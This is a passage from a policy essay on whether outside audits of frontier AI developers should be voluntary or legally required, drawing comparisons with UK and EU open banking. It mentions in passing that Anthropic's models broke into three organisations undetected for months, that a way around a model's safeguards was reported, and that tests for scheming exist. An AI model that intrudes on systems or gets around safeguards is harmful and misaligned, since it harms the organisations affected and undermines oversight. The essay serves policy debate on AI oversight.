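Freedman and Hadfield argue that a company should not decide how outsiders check it, just as Boeing does not decide alone whether its planes are ready to fly. They say the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies disclosed them. This is overstated in OpenAI's case, since Freedman and Hadfield themselves report that Hugging Face's security team had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's incidents support the claim better, because its models had broken into three organisations and the company discovered this only months later, when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement.

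Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, and Hadfield helped develop the idea. Both therefore have a stake in its adoption, but their point about disclosure still holds.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is the best example in favor of voluntary arrangements, because Anthropic gave up its veto over findings without a law requiring it to. But another chief executive could take that veto back. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a safety regime that depends on which CEO is in charge "is not a safety regime". Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, makes a similar objection to the US government's voluntary testing, which developers can leave at any time.

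However, a legal duty doesn't necessarily stop developers from setting the terms. Illinois and the EU's code both let developers choose who examines them. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing non-profit AVERI, has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

Governments can also misuse control over the terms of access. Sexton reports that the US government used an export-control order in June 2026 to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around its safeguards. Officials later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. Sexton concludes that Congress should replace improvised decisions with a predictable procedure, but warns that a future administration could use a legal power over releases for reasons other than safety.

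### Rivals that skip the audit

Brundage and colleagues doubt that markets can get every developer to accept audits. Some developers may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners, and others, such as Safe Superintelligence, have no business customers to demand an audit. If a careless company caused a disaster, the public might lose trust in the whole industry, which would hurt careful companies too.

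Competition can also raise standards, as when OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of editorial independence. But a company can match a rival's promise much faster than it can provide the same access, and customers may not notice the difference.

The delay an audit causes probably matters more than its fee. A developer that waits 20 business days for outside tests gives a less careful rival a four-week lead. A shared legal duty to wait removes that disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not against developers outside the law's reach. To avoid delaying releases at all, Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data and the company's response to warning signs while training continues.

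### Rules ahead of the science

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes a careful case against early rules. Nuclear regulators study a limited set of ways a reactor core could be damaged, and drug regulators measure effects chosen in advance. AI could cause many more kinds of harm, and good methods for managing them might take decades to develop. Until then, Karnofsky wants companies to adopt rough commitments and revise them as problems appear. A premature rule could obstruct that work. But Karnofsky also warns that moving too slowly could mean tolerating high risk, so the argument supports adaptable rules more than it supports having none.

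Evaluators still disagree about basic questions. The UK AI Security Institute lists as an open question whether a test should start from a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to real harm. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, wants legislators to define what an audit measures before they require one (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) calls current practice "strikingly thin" but draws the opposite conclusion, that governing AI requires continuing evaluation with a basis in law.

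Supporters of a duty reply that the law can set the required result and leave the tests to experts. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, present this as the answer to two problems. Legislatures struggle to turn their aims into technical rules quickly, and relying on industry standards lets private companies make value judgments that belong to the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, verifiers would lose their licence if their proposed methods became obsolete. Fathom (2026) praises the bill for not fixing one testing method in law.

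This design avoids locking in a poor test, but someone still has to define an acceptable risk. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post, argues for imposing the duty first and setting the standard later through rulemaking. The danger is that companies may have to comply with the duty long before anyone defines the standard.

Loose rules hurt UK open banking more than rigid ones did. In PYMNTS's *Former UK Open Banking Head Urges US to Learn Its Playbook*, Bill Roberts, who led the work at the CMA, says its biggest mistake was to let banks design the login process. Customers faced alarming warnings, extra clicks and repeated security questions, and the scheme lost about six months before it set standards. The comparison with AI auditing is limited, because a regulator can recognise a bad login page much more easily than a bad test for scheming. It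 still suggests setting rules for what is already understood, such as time, access and the right to publish, even while the tests are undecided.

### Minimum compliance and trust

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. Assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. British banks behaved similarly when they built the payments the CMA required and delayed the others. The Illinois law could encourage the same habit because it punishes breaking a promise but not making a weak one.

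California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan answers that voluntary testing can also be meant to reassure the public rather than find faults, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Even a legal minimum, if demanding enough, may require more than a reluctant company would otherwise do.

The argument that voluntary arrangements build trust is stronger. METR's position at Anthropic grew out of earlier work together, and staff who regard evaluators as colleagues may mention problems that no statute would have told an auditor to look for. An Illinois auditor has a right only to "materials". But Hatheway notes that evaluators without a relationship with the labs often cannot get full access to models and training data. Evaluators may also hold back to keep a developer's trust.

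A legal duty would not stop Anthropic from giving METR more access than the law required. But developers that had to deal with a compulsory auditor might be less willing to listen to voluntary reviewers. No compulsory audit of a frontier developer has begun, so nobody knows whether this would happen.

When a trusted evaluator finds a problem that is expensive to fix, it can persuade the company to delay a release, but only someone with legal power can order the delay. Miranda Bogen, CDT's chief technologist, warns that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

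### Leaks

Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "transparency-security trade-off" from arms control to describe a problem: the information that outsiders need in order to trust a company is often the information it most needs to protect. More evaluators also mean more chances of a leak. If, for illustration, ten independent evaluators each had a 1% chance of leaking secrets in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%. A legal duty might also force a developer to admit an evaluator with poor security.

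Licensing could exclude such evaluators. A law can also require access without requiring anyone to hand over a copy of the model. The test of Google's Gemini in a secure enclave shows that this can work for at least one kind of test. MINT Research notes that the researchers behind the test knew of no outsider who had received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that test questions could stay secret. Fear of handing over weights is therefore a poor objection to most audit laws, though it does apply to the European Commission's power to ask for them.

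Representative Josh Gottheimer would assign reviews of AI systems to the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency experienced in keeping secrets. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Under a bill introduced on 10 November, developers would have to give the NSA access before release, normally for 30 days. This might reduce leaks, but the public would probably learn less than it does from METR.

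### Costs and new entrants

*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from Amuse on X, a political commentator's newsletter, argues that a laboratory of 12 engineers cannot absorb delays or keep scarce assessors on retainer as a large company can. It also reports that a 2025 Cato Institute study called audit procedures a natural way for big firms to capture regulation. Broadband Breakfast reports that a paper Bogen co-wrote warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competition. This concern deserves attention because OpenAI itself is asking for the rules.

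The laws and bills partly address this by exempting small companies. For the smallest company that Illinois covers, a $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act applies its licensed-verifier provisions only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years.

The newsletter acknowledges these exemptions but describes the wait for assessors as a greater concern. A company that has just crossed the threshold might wait months while established rivals keep every qualified team busy. The newsletter suggests that regulators publish waiting times and let developers carry evidence from one assessor to another. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report on the verifier market every year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, though the reports would not themselves add assessors. Gottheimer's bill addresses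 delay more directly by allowing release if the government misses its deadline.

### Does the argument for open banking apply?

Roberts also makes a general argument for compulsion, that when a market is working badly, "it is not a right answer to use market forces" to repair it. PYMNTS's *Open Banking* (2025) similarly concludes that a market-led approach is unlikely to solve a competition problem. The argument depends on banks having no reason to help their competitors.

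Land and Roberts (2021), in *Open Banking the UK Experience*, stress that the CMA was trying to improve competition. AI audits, by contrast, are meant to prevent harm, and developers underinvest in them because outsiders bear much of that harm. Roberts thinks the United States may need lighter rules than Britain, where four banks hold about 85% of the market. Breaking up the big AI companies would not solve the safety problem, because small developers would also ignore harm to outsiders.

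More competition helped in banking, but in AI the race to release models may be part of the problem. The British order also made it easier for newcomers to enter the market, whereas an audit duty makes entry more expensive. Babina and colleagues' results on investment and lending therefore cannot show that compelled access makes AI safer. Gujarat's factories are a closer comparison, because their pollution also harmed outsiders. There, a legal duty to be audited produced mostly false reports until researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

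The banking argument does apply to bargaining over access, since an evaluator, like Plaid, cannot turn to a rival company for what it needs. The evaluator has less leverage than Plaid had, because few people will complain if it is shut out. That is a reason to set terms of access by law, whether or not the law also requires audits.

Roberts's argument also has critics within banking. In *Why Data Interoperability Is Harder Than It Looks*, Bowman (2021) found that open banking had not yet noticeably strengthened competition in Britain, and warned that repeating it elsewhere would take more time, money and effort than many supporters expected. Later evidence on small-business lending is more favourable, but the warning about effort has held up. According to PYMNTS's *Open Banking Series*, the American approach also spared companies from reconciling open-banking rules with conflicting privacy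 rules.

Roberts recommends starting with firm rules and relaxing them as newcomers grow stronger. AI policy in the United States has mostly done the opposite, starting with voluntary agreements and then turning some of them into law. This order lets legislators copy what works, but developers set the terms in the meantime.

### Mixed designs

The FRONTIER Act combines demands from both sides. The government sets the goal and issues the licences, but the tests and verifiers are private, and developers choose and pay the verifiers. OpenAI and Fathom both support the bill, although Fathom wants officials to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Sexton objects, more basically, that the bill never requires anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it.

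Brundage and colleagues suggest government purchasing as a middle course. A health or defence department could refuse to buy AI from any developer that hasn't been audited to a stated depth. Developers would remain free to decline the audit, but those that don't sell to governments would feel no pressure to accept one.

Connecticut offers a reward instead. The Institute for Law and AI describes a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers whose certificates help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. Such a reward could favor careless audits. In the invented example, the developer expects to pay 3% of $200 million, or $6 million, before any audit. If a certificate halved that liability, a careless $1 million audit that prevented nothing would save the developer $3 million and leave it $2 million better off, while a thorough $5 million audit would save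 it $4 million and leave it $1 million worse off. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving companies a broad shield for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

The table applies the five questions to the main regimes. The question about publication doesn't arise for bank data, which customers share privately.

| Regime | Who may demand access? | To what? | On whose terms? | Who pays? | Who may publish? |
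|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British open banking | Any licensed firm with the customer's consent | Account data and payments | The regulator's, with one standard | Banks | Does not arise |
| EU open banking | Any licensed firm with the customer's consent | Account data and payments | The law's, with several industry standards | Banks | Does not arise |
| US bank contracts | Nobody | What the contract lists | Those the bank and aggregator agree | Increasingly, aggregators | Does not arise |
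| Voluntary reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic | Nobody | What the developer agrees to show | Negotiated | Varies; METR takes no fee for risk assessments | Varies; METR can publish its Anthropic findings without a veto |
| White House accord | Nobody | Evidence on whether controls work as intended | Largely the company's | The company hires the auditor | No public report promised |
| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, model, weights and source code | The Commission's | Article 92 sets no fee | No duty to publish results |
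| EU code of practice | Evaluators the developer accepts | "Adequate" access and information | The code's, as the developer applies it | Access to released models is free | Evaluators of released models, after a limited delay; otherwise a company summary |
| Illinois | The auditor the developer hires | Necessary materials | The law's, but the developer picks the auditor | The developer | The developer, with redactions |
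| California | Nobody | What the contract lists | Negotiated, with state criteria for verifiers | Whoever hires the verifier | Whoever the contract permits |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Auditors and licensed verifiers the developer hires | Necessary materials, staff and systems | The law's and the Commerce Department's | The developer | The developer must publish a redacted compliance audit |

Only the British and EU banking rules let any licensed outsider demand access. In AI, the European Commission can demand access for itself and its appointees, while other outsiders get access only if the developer chooses or accepts them.
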